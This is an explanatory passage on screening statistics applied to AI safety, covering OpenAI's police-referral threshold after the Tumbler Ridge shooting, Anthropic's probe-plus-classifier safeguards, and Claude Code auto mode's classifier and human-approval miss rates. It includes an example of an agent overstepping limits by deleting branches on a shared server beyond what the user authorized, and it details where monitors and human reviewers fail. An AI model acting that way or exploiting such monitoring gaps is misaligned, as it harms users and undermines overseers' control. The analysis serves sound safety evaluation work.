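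Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to a better classifier. Its staff rewrote the rules that define which content to block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. That wording leaves room for some increase in misses. Rewriting the rules also changed what counts as a case. If a company decides that questions about vaccine side effects were never dangerous, its false alarms fall without any improvement in its ability to detect people making weapons.

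The update helped patients, students and doctors much more than biologists. Fable 5 still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The remaining false alarms therefore affect people whose ordinary work most resembles the misuse Anthropic fears, and who might do the most good with the model.

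One way to help them is to use a different base rate. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. If weapon makers are a hundred times rarer among verified professionals than among anonymous users, the cost rule requires evidence a hundred times as strong before blocking a professional's request. Verification is weak against insiders, however. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at an American biodefense laboratory, who would presumably have passed any such check.

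### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

OpenAI faced a much harsher version of the problem. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some of them recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's leaders banned the account but decided not to tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the town's secondary school.

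The automated screen had worked, since it picked out one account among hundreds of millions. The miss came later, at the much higher threshold for calling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers two weeks after the attack that the company's old test for a referral was whether it could see "credible and imminent planning". Under the new test, a referral does not require the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states the current policy, under which the company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

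O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Her letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so at least some of the change to a looser rule probably came before the attack, though many news reports described the rule as a response to it. If some of the change did come first, OpenAI had a rule that might have caught the case but didn't apply it to an account it had already closed. Medical laboratories that improve a test must likewise decide whether to retest the old samples they have stored. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

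The ban had also failed, and no change to the referral threshold would have fixed that. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and O'Leary admitted that OpenAI found it only after the police had released her name.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of referrals that led to an arrest or a charge. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, so it made about one referral per 6 million users in those three months, and by that measure its threshold is still extremely strict.

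OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also questioned using such messages as evidence without the whole conversation.

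OpenAI may have saved the boy's life, or a man who would never have harmed his son may have spent 54 days in custody. The arrest makes it impossible to see what he would have done, just as operating on a cancer makes it impossible to see whether it was overdiagnosed. Police could still learn from the referrals as a group, for instance by tracking how often officers found a weapon or concrete preparations.

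### What one terrible miss can prove

The usual argument from Tumbler Ridge is that OpenAI should report more, because it had the evidence, didn't report it, and eight people died. The case does support several criticisms of OpenAI. Employees who read the conversations saw signs of an imminent risk, the company had no effective way to keep a banned user out, and its reporting threshold was high enough to exclude someone who later committed mass murder.

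The argument leaves out the other accounts that looked equally worrying. Everybody now reads Van Rootselaar's messages knowing what she did, just as the reviewers of the Irish smear tests knew which women had developed cancer. In June 2025 hers was one of an unknown number of accounts with violent content. Some of their owners were writing fiction, and others were angry and would calm down. A parent with obsessive-compulsive disorder may describe unwanted, horrifying thoughts of hurting a child without being a danger to the child.

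The argument weakens as that group grows. Suppose one person in it kills eight people each year, and a referral has an even chance of stopping the attack. Referring everyone in the group then saves four lives a year on average. If the group has 100 members, hardly anyone would object. If it has 100,000, the police must investigate 25,000 people for each life saved, and they would probably rush most of those investigations.

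OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many referrals it takes to save a life. If the company would now refer an account like that one, and reviewers apply the new rule consistently, then accounts at least as worrying are among the 200-odd referred each quarter, or somewhat over 800 a year. On the assumptions above, that is about 200 referrals per life saved. Many people would accept that, even if a few of the referrals were as bad as the Brazilian one would be if the farmer is innocent. The estimate is too low if reviewers overlook many similar accounts, and it assumes one attack a year without showing that this is realistic. Still, it makes the looser rule look defensible. It doesn't support loosening the rule much further, since the accounts that would be added are presumably less dangerous and more numerous.

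The even chance of stopping the attack could also be too high. In January 2018 someone close to Nikolas Cruz warned the FBI's tip line that he had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI later admitted it had never passed the warning to its Miami office. Five weeks after the call, Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. A police force that gets more tips than it can follow up will miss some of the good ones, so each weak referral can make police less likely to act on a strong one.

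### A weaker model, a ban or a police visit

No single threshold can be right for every response. The table below compares three responses with doing nothing, and all its inputs are invented. One unit of harm is the annoyance of one unnecessary fallback, and a completed attack does 10 million units.

| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Chance of stopping a real attack | Worthwhile if the chance of a real case exceeds |
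|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a weaker model | 1 | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Ban | 500 | 20% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Police visit | 100,000 | 50% | about 1 in 50 |

The inputs are debatable, but they would have to change enormously before the same threshold suited both a fallback and a police visit. The third column matters as much as the second. If the police could stop only 5% of attacks, a visit would be justified only when the chance of an attack was about one in six or higher.

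OpenAI uses different thresholds for different actions. After an automated flag, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and either dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. Only a small share of cases get a deeper investigation, which can lead to a referral to police. A user can appeal a ban but can't undo a police visit. Even when staff dismiss a flag, the user loses a little privacy because a stranger has read the conversation.

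In October 2026 OpenAI added milder steps. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. These steps give reviewers options between a ban and doing nothing when they think a user is worrying but not dangerous enough to report to the police.

Some of the new limits don't depend on judging a user's intent. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and it will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even when nothing suggests a violent purpose. These blanket rules correspond to the bottom row of the earlier cost table, and they make sense only where the withheld information is worth very little to innocent users. The rule for teenagers also depends on software that estimates a user's age. An adult mistaken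 for a teenager can correct the error only by proving their age to an outside verification company.

The threshold should also depend on who is in danger. OpenAI has kept suicidal users out of its police referrals, citing the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations in a statement quoted by TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. There are good reasons for the difference. A suicidal person may stop confiding in anyone if doing so brings the police, and a frightening visit could make things worse. A relative or friend can often do more good with less risk of harm, which is the idea behind the trusted contact feature.

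### Who pays for the errors and who chooses

In medicine the same person usually bears both kinds of error. A woman deciding whether to have a mammogram risks a false alarm in return for a better chance of surviving cancer, and she can decline. With dangerous uses of AI, users bear the false alarms, while the misses mostly harm people who never took part, such as the children in Tumbler Ridge. Asking each user how many false alarms they would accept can't settle where to set the threshold, because most of the benefit of catching dangerous uses goes to other people.

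The company that sets the threshold bears only part of the harm from either kind of error. It loses some customers when it blocks too much, but hardly anyone outside notices when a chemist wastes an afternoon because of a block. A missed threat hurts the company little until something terrible happens, when it can hurt a great deal. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), and the province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (iNFOnews.ca, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). A company under that kind of pressure has a strong incentive to report more people than the evidence warrants, unless wrongful reports also hurt it.

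When The Next Web covered OpenAI's apology in April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. The employees who wanted to call the police and the executives who overruled them applied different private standards to the same conversations. The new rule is also voluntary, so OpenAI can tighten it again at any time.

US law already decides what companies must report about child sexual abuse, which is any apparent abuse material they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its referrals over violence. A legal duty works fairly well for this material because possessing it is a crime and reviewers can usually recognize it, although many of the reports that reached German police involved no crime. Violent fantasies are usually legal, so a similar duty to report threats would need a definition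 of "threat", and whoever wrote it would set the reporting threshold for every chatbot in the country.

Governments could start by requiring the figures needed for a judgment, including how many accounts reviewers considered, how many they referred, and how many of the referred cases the police found to involve a real danger. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027. As Rijo notes, it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans, and it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful enough to share.

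## How are alarms checked, and do human reviewers catch rare cases?

Screening programs rarely act on a first alarm. In a *two-stage screen*, everyone gets a cheap test, and the people it flags get a more careful check that would be too slow or expensive to give everyone. The second check can be another blood test, a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. It clears most false alarms but also wrongly clears some real cases.

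### Two tests for HIV, or three

A false HIV diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong treatment, so WHO wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct. According to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, each test must be at least 99% sensitive and 98% specific. A single such test falls far short of WHO's target. The table shows the results for 10,000 people when each test only just meets the standard and a diagnosis requires every test to be positive.

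| People with HIV | Tests required | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 1 | 495 | 190 | 72% |
| 500 (5%) | 2 | 490 | 4 | 99.2% |
| 100 (1%) | 1 | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| 100 (1%) | 2 | 98 | 4 | 96% |
| 100 (1%) | 3 | 97 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

If the two tests' errors are independent, their false positive rates multiply, from 2% to 0.04%. Their sensitivities also multiply, from 99% to about 98%. In the 5% population, the second test removes 186 false positives but misses five people who have HIV. Any imperfect second test misses some cases this way, although a clinic can recover some of them by retesting people whose results disagree.

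WHO recommends two positive tests before diagnosing HIV in countries where at least 5% of adults have it, and three elsewhere. Cameroon, where the rate is 2.7%, has had to plan for a third test. *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests* compared eight rapid tests there on about 100 samples without HIV. Four produced no false positives, and the worst produced four, twice the false-positive rate WHO allows.

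### When both tests make the same mistake

Multiplying the error rates is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose a quarter of the 190 people the first test wrongly flagged have something in their blood that also triggers the second test. About 50 false positives would then remain instead of four, and only 91% of the diagnoses would be correct. The second test's false positive rate in the general population would be the same, but it would be much higher among the people the first test wrongly flagged, who are the only people without the disease to take it.

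Different HIV tests can wrongly flag the same samples. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* simulated sequences of tests using 2,780 samples from six sites in Africa. With some two-test sequences, as few as 75.8% of positive diagnoses were correct, partly because some tests performed poorly and partly because the tests shared false positives. When a simple confirmatory test of another kind followed the rapid test, at least 98.1% were correct.

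Shared misses have a different effect, which depends on how a program combines its tests. If two tests each miss 10% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of harmless people, independently of each other, a program that requires both to flag a person misses 19% of cases and wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless people. A program that requires only one flag misses just 1% of cases but wrongly flags almost 10% of harmless people. Shared misses undermine the one-flag program, because a second test doesn't help if it misses the same cases. They do less harm when both tests must flag a person, because the program already misses any case that one test misses.

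Breast screening in England has two people read each mammogram, and usually a third reader or a group settles any disagreement. According to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, both readers work through batches of 30 to 50 women in the same order, at about two women a minute. If both tire toward the end, they could miss the same cancers. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had found that readers recalled 2.3% more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. So the CO-OPS trial, which covered about 1.2 million women, gave the second reader the batch in a different order. In 2016 it reported no difference in the number of cancers found, so evidently readers tiring at the same point in the batch wasn't an important cause of shared misses.

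### A probe that costs almost nothing

The classifiers that guard Anthropic's models against weapons questions work in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues built the first stage as a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while it writes an answer. The probe adds so little compute that it can run on all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, made from a small Claude model, reads both sides of the conversation. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Because a very high probe score still counts, the second stage can't overrule the first as freely as a second HIV test can.

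The researchers tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the classifier, and the whole system flagged about 500. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that read every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

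When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design for comparison, it flagged 0.073% of production traffic, well below the 0.38% originally reported for that generation. An intermediate two-stage version flagged 0.036%, slightly less than the final system's 0.05%. The final system's clearest advantage is its lower running cost.

The new system also seems harder to get past, though this is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in some 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, while testers of the older design found 13 in 695,000 attempts, a rate nearly four times higher. But with only one discovery, the new system's true rate could be more than five times the observed rate, which would make it worse than the old system.

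A test on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks provides better evidence. A probe combined with a classifier let fewer harmful answers through than two classifiers combined, even though the second classifier took far more compute to run than the probe. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. As with the HIV tests, a second check helps more if it works differently from the first.

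### The second stage of auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Harmless steps, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. Other actions go through a quick first stage, in which the model is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the same material again in a second stage, this time reasoning before it decides.

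Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the results of each stage:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 real cases were "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to clean up a project's old branches, and it starts deleting branches on the shared server.

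Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise miss rate. Auto mode's 17% means it missed nine, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% corresponds to three or four misses and a range of about 2% to 18%. Although the ranges overlap, the second stage can only add misses, because it checks only what the first has flagged. How many it adds is uncertain.

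Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, which is a guess. Among 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would block nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would block eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would let through one more dangerous action but block about 800 fewer harmless ones.

By the rule for setting thresholds, that trade is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 800 times as bad as an unnecessary block. After a block, the agent usually has to retry only once, and losing a company's database is surely worse than 800 retries. But auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Users who often had to step in might switch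 off the checks, which Claude Code allows, and then nothing would stop the dangerous actions.

### The spectrum effect

Auto mode missed 17% of the real cases but only 5.7% of the artificial ones. Medical researchers call this kind of difference the *spectrum effect*, meaning that a test's sensitivity depends on how obvious the cases are. A well-known example is the blood test for CEA, a protein that doctors once hoped would reveal bowel cancer early. In a 1969 study, CEA was raised in 35 of 36 patients, most of whom had advanced disease. Later studies included patients with small, early tumors, which are the most important ones for a screening program to find, and the test missed many of them.

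A shift toward subtler cases lowers a classifier's sensitivity, whereas a lower base rate does not. An independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had found, as the spectrum effect predicts. Because no single figure can describe how much such a classifier misses, developers need to report which cases they used so that buyers can judge whether those resemble the ones they are worried about.

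### Why people miss what they seldom see

The last check is often a person. OpenAI's reviewers read flagged conversations, radiologists read mammograms, and airport staff look at X-rays of bags. They may all spend hours looking at harmless cases, and psychologists have found that this makes them miss more of the harmful ones.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. This became known as the *low-prevalence effect*.

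Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), 14 radiologists at an American hospital agreed to have test cases mixed into their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12% on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

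The two settings differed in stakes as well as in the number of cancers, since nobody's health depended on the laboratory session. Evans and colleagues argue that people would, if anything, try harder with patients who seem real, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the extra misses in the clinic.

The effect may be much larger for extremely rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Professionals would presumably do better than people playing for fun. Still, the game provides data on targets so rare that few laboratory studies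 test them, because doing so takes an enormous number of trials.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from harmless items stayed about the same, but they required more evidence before reporting a target. They moved to a stricter threshold on the same ROC curve.

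Some of the searchers' shift is sensible, since the cost rule requires stronger evidence when cases are rarer. But the rule also accounts for how bad a miss is, and searchers seem to shift mostly because they have learned what to expect. A reviewer who has dismissed 500 flags in a row has learned that "harmless" is nearly always right, which is a poor guide if the next flag concerns a planned attack.

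Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most working reviewers don't get feedback that quickly, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, so some weaker results may never have been published.

An AI company's reviewers see only flagged traffic, so the relevant prevalence for them is the share of flags that are real. In the earlier weapons example, one alarm in 560 was real, or 0.18%. A reviewer with that queue would come across real cases about as rarely as the players came across the rarest items in the game. For messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, about one alarm in 21 was real, so the problem of missing rare cases should be milder. A classifier with fewer false alarms saves reviewers'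 time and probably also makes them better at spotting the real cases.

A reviewer who can dismiss a flag works like a second HIV test, because both checks must catch a case before the company acts on it. If a classifier catches 90% of cases and reviewers recognize 70% of those, the company acts on only 63% of all cases.

### Alarm fatigue and attempts to cure it

People who hear too many false alarms start to ignore alarms, which is called *alarm fatigue* or the "cry wolf" effect. It can make a machine and a human reviewer together perform worse than either would alone. A reviewer who no longer trusts a classifier's flags may dismiss them without reading them properly.

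A false alarm can also draw attention away from a real threat. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested professional airport screeners with simulated software that drew a red frame around possible explosives. Sometimes the frame marked a harmless object in a bag that had a knife elsewhere. Screeners who got these misplaced alarms missed more knives. A content reviewer could similarly miss a real threat if a classifier highlighted a violent song lyric 20 messages earlier.

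European rules give airport screeners a break of at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of looking at X-rays. Other remedies have mostly been disappointing. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed in experiments, such as making people wait before they answer or showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at yet. One method that did work was asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target, whether or not they thought one was there. But airport screeners using this method would have to pick something out of every bag. When researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the low-prevalence effect came back.

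Adding known targets is more promising. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which a batch of bags with many banned objects improved detection by newly trained airport screeners, and the improvement lasted when threats became rare again. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among L-shaped figures and scattered 50 extra Ts through a block of 250 trials. The students found more of the other Ts without raising noticeably more false alarms. In a later experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and detection of each letter improved in proportion to how often it appeared among the extra targets.

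At airports in many countries, software already projects images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was fake. Agencies use this mainly to train screeners and check each one's performance, but it may also improve detection.

Not all the evidence favors planting cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier set of experiments, bursts of common targets also increased false alarms. The title *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* suggests that a second reader may help as much as planted cases.

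AI companies could cheaply plant dangerous conversations in their reviewers' queues. Even if this didn't make reviewers more alert, it would measure how many such cases they miss. The planted cases would have to resemble real ones, though. Reviewers who practice on crude bomb threats may get no better at noticing a subtle one, just as students who saw extra Ts got little better at finding Os.

### Software that tells radiologists where to look

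The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could help radiologists find breast cancer, which is rare among the women screened. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

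*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The workload and detection figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
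| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more missed cancers that appear between screenings. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more. There were 12% fewer of these cancers with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out a 20% increase but doesn't prove that AI reduces the number of such cancers.

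The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save some women's lives. Most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Longer follow-up is needed to tell how many women benefited.

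MASAI is still the best evidence that software and people can work well together on a rare target. One reason may be how it divided the work. About a tenth of mammograms get a score of 10, and in a Norwegian study the version of the software used in MASAI gave that score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Cancer is therefore nearly nine times as common in that group as among all women screened, and MASAI had a second radiologist read those mammograms. A newer version was better at recognizing the cancers that radiologists already find, giving 93.5% of them the top score. It did not improve on cancers that had shown up between screenings, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

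### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Human approval did far worse in a study of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them what it would measure. They worked in an environment made for the study, where Claude Code asked them to approve its commands. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.)

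The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in the session, but only about 5% of those that came after they had answered 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
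|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

As the bottom row shows, the testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands that it missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, the two together would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If both had to agree to block a command, they would have stopped only 13%, although people would probably pay more attention to a request that a classifier had just flagged.

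There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to programmers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They were also paid to complete a task and may have seen refusing a command as an obstacle to finishing it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product, and it didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for a classifier to catch than ambiguous ones.

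Data from real usage suggest the same but are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9%.

Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they would also differ if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in one mode than in the other.

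### What "human in the loop" can mean

Companies and regulators often describe an AI system as safe because there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves what it does. The phrase covers very different jobs. A programmer who answers a hundred permission requests a day is looking for a very rare target in the middle of other work, without the training or breaks that airport screeners get. Given the low-prevalence effect and alarm fatigue, we should expect this person to miss a lot. Even if the true catch rate is several times higher than 13.6%, most of the dangerous commands would get through.

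Making the person responsible for the decision doesn't solve this, because it shifts the blame without making the next accident less likely. If an agent wipes a database after its user clicked "approve", the company can say that the user authorized it.

People seem to do better when they have fewer decisions to make and each one matters more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a large task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or efficiency, but they show that users read the plans. A person who sees a plan to move a company's data to a new server can ask whether there is a backup, while someone looking at the 60th command in the same job may not know which server it affects.

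Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. It still advises users to personally review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if such changes are rare enough for someone to read each one carefully. A company that relies on human approval for anything dangerous should plant test cases among the real requests and publish the share its reviewers catch, as it would for a classifier.

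## How can a one-in-a-million failure rate be measured?

A company can measure how many dangerous commands its reviewers miss by planting some. The AI system's own failure rate is harder to measure, because the developer has to wait for failures to occur on their own. The obvious method is to run the system many times, check every answer and count the bad ones. At a rate of one in a million, that takes millions of answers and a nearly perfect way of checking them.

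### Three million clean trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which the European Commission follows when setting upper limits on the rate of side effects that nobody has observed.

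A developer therefore needs three million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials, and if three fail, about 7.8 million.

A good system can easily fail this test. A system that fails once in two million trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. The test also gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate a one-in-a-million rate to within about 20%, the developer would need to see around 100 failures, which would take about 100 million trials.

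Published evaluations are usually far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never showed one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 test runs. By the rule of three, the true rate of that misbehavior could still be as high as 1 in 930.

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why testing can't establish the very highest levels of reliability. They wrote in *Communications of the ACM* about software for passenger aircraft, where the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and the testers had no strong opinion about it beforehand. Then:

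chance of no failure in the next t hours = T / (T + t)

A program that has run for a year without failing has about an even chance of running for another year without failing. To get even odds of a billion hours without a failure, testers would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as experience with similar software and mathematical proofs, and judged that these couldn't make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

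The same formula works for a chatbot if interactions replace hours. After a million clean trials, the chance that the next million will also be clean is about one half. A chatbot with a billion interactions a day gets through a million in 86 seconds. Its chance of a day without a failure would be about one in 1,000. The developer would need 365 billion clean trials for even odds of a clean year. Testing before release can therefore support a claim like "fewer than one failure in a million", but not a claim that some catastrophic failure will never happen.

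This assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the developer tests three million ordinary questions and users then ask a new kind, the limit of one in a million doesn't apply to the new kind. Strictly speaking, every update to the model also resets the count of trials to zero.

### When the grader fails more often than the model

A large AI company can easily generate three million answers. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's users sent that many messages in under two minutes. Checking the answers is harder, because a person who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours. Developers therefore have another AI model grade the answers, but this grader also makes mistakes.

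Suppose a chatbot fails 10 times in a million interactions, and a grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. The grader would flag about 1,010 answers, about 1,000 of them good. A developer who reported the share of flagged answers as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about 100.

Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. The share of people who test positive, r, comes from real cases and false alarms together, so r = p × s + (1 − p) × f, where p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Solving for p gives

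p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, r is 0.00101, f is 0.001 and s is 1, so the calculated p is 10 in a million, which is correct. But the developer has to know f almost exactly. The table shows what happens if the developer assumes a false positive rate of 0.1% and the true rate is slightly different.

| Grader's real false positive rate | Flags per million | Corrected failure rate per million |
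|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 910 | −90 |
| 0.10% | 1,010 | 10 |
| 0.11% | 1,110 | 110 |

The estimate in the top row is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate, so the developer would notice the error. The estimate in the bottom row looks reasonable but is eleven times too high. To estimate the failure rate to within 50%, the developer would need to measure the false positive rate on roughly 150 million answers already known to be good.

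Even if the developer knew the false positive rate exactly, a million interactions would be too few to tell whether there were any real failures. The number of flags would vary by about 32 from one million interactions to the next by chance, which is three times the number of real failures. The developer would need about 40 million interactions to distinguish 10 failures per million from none.

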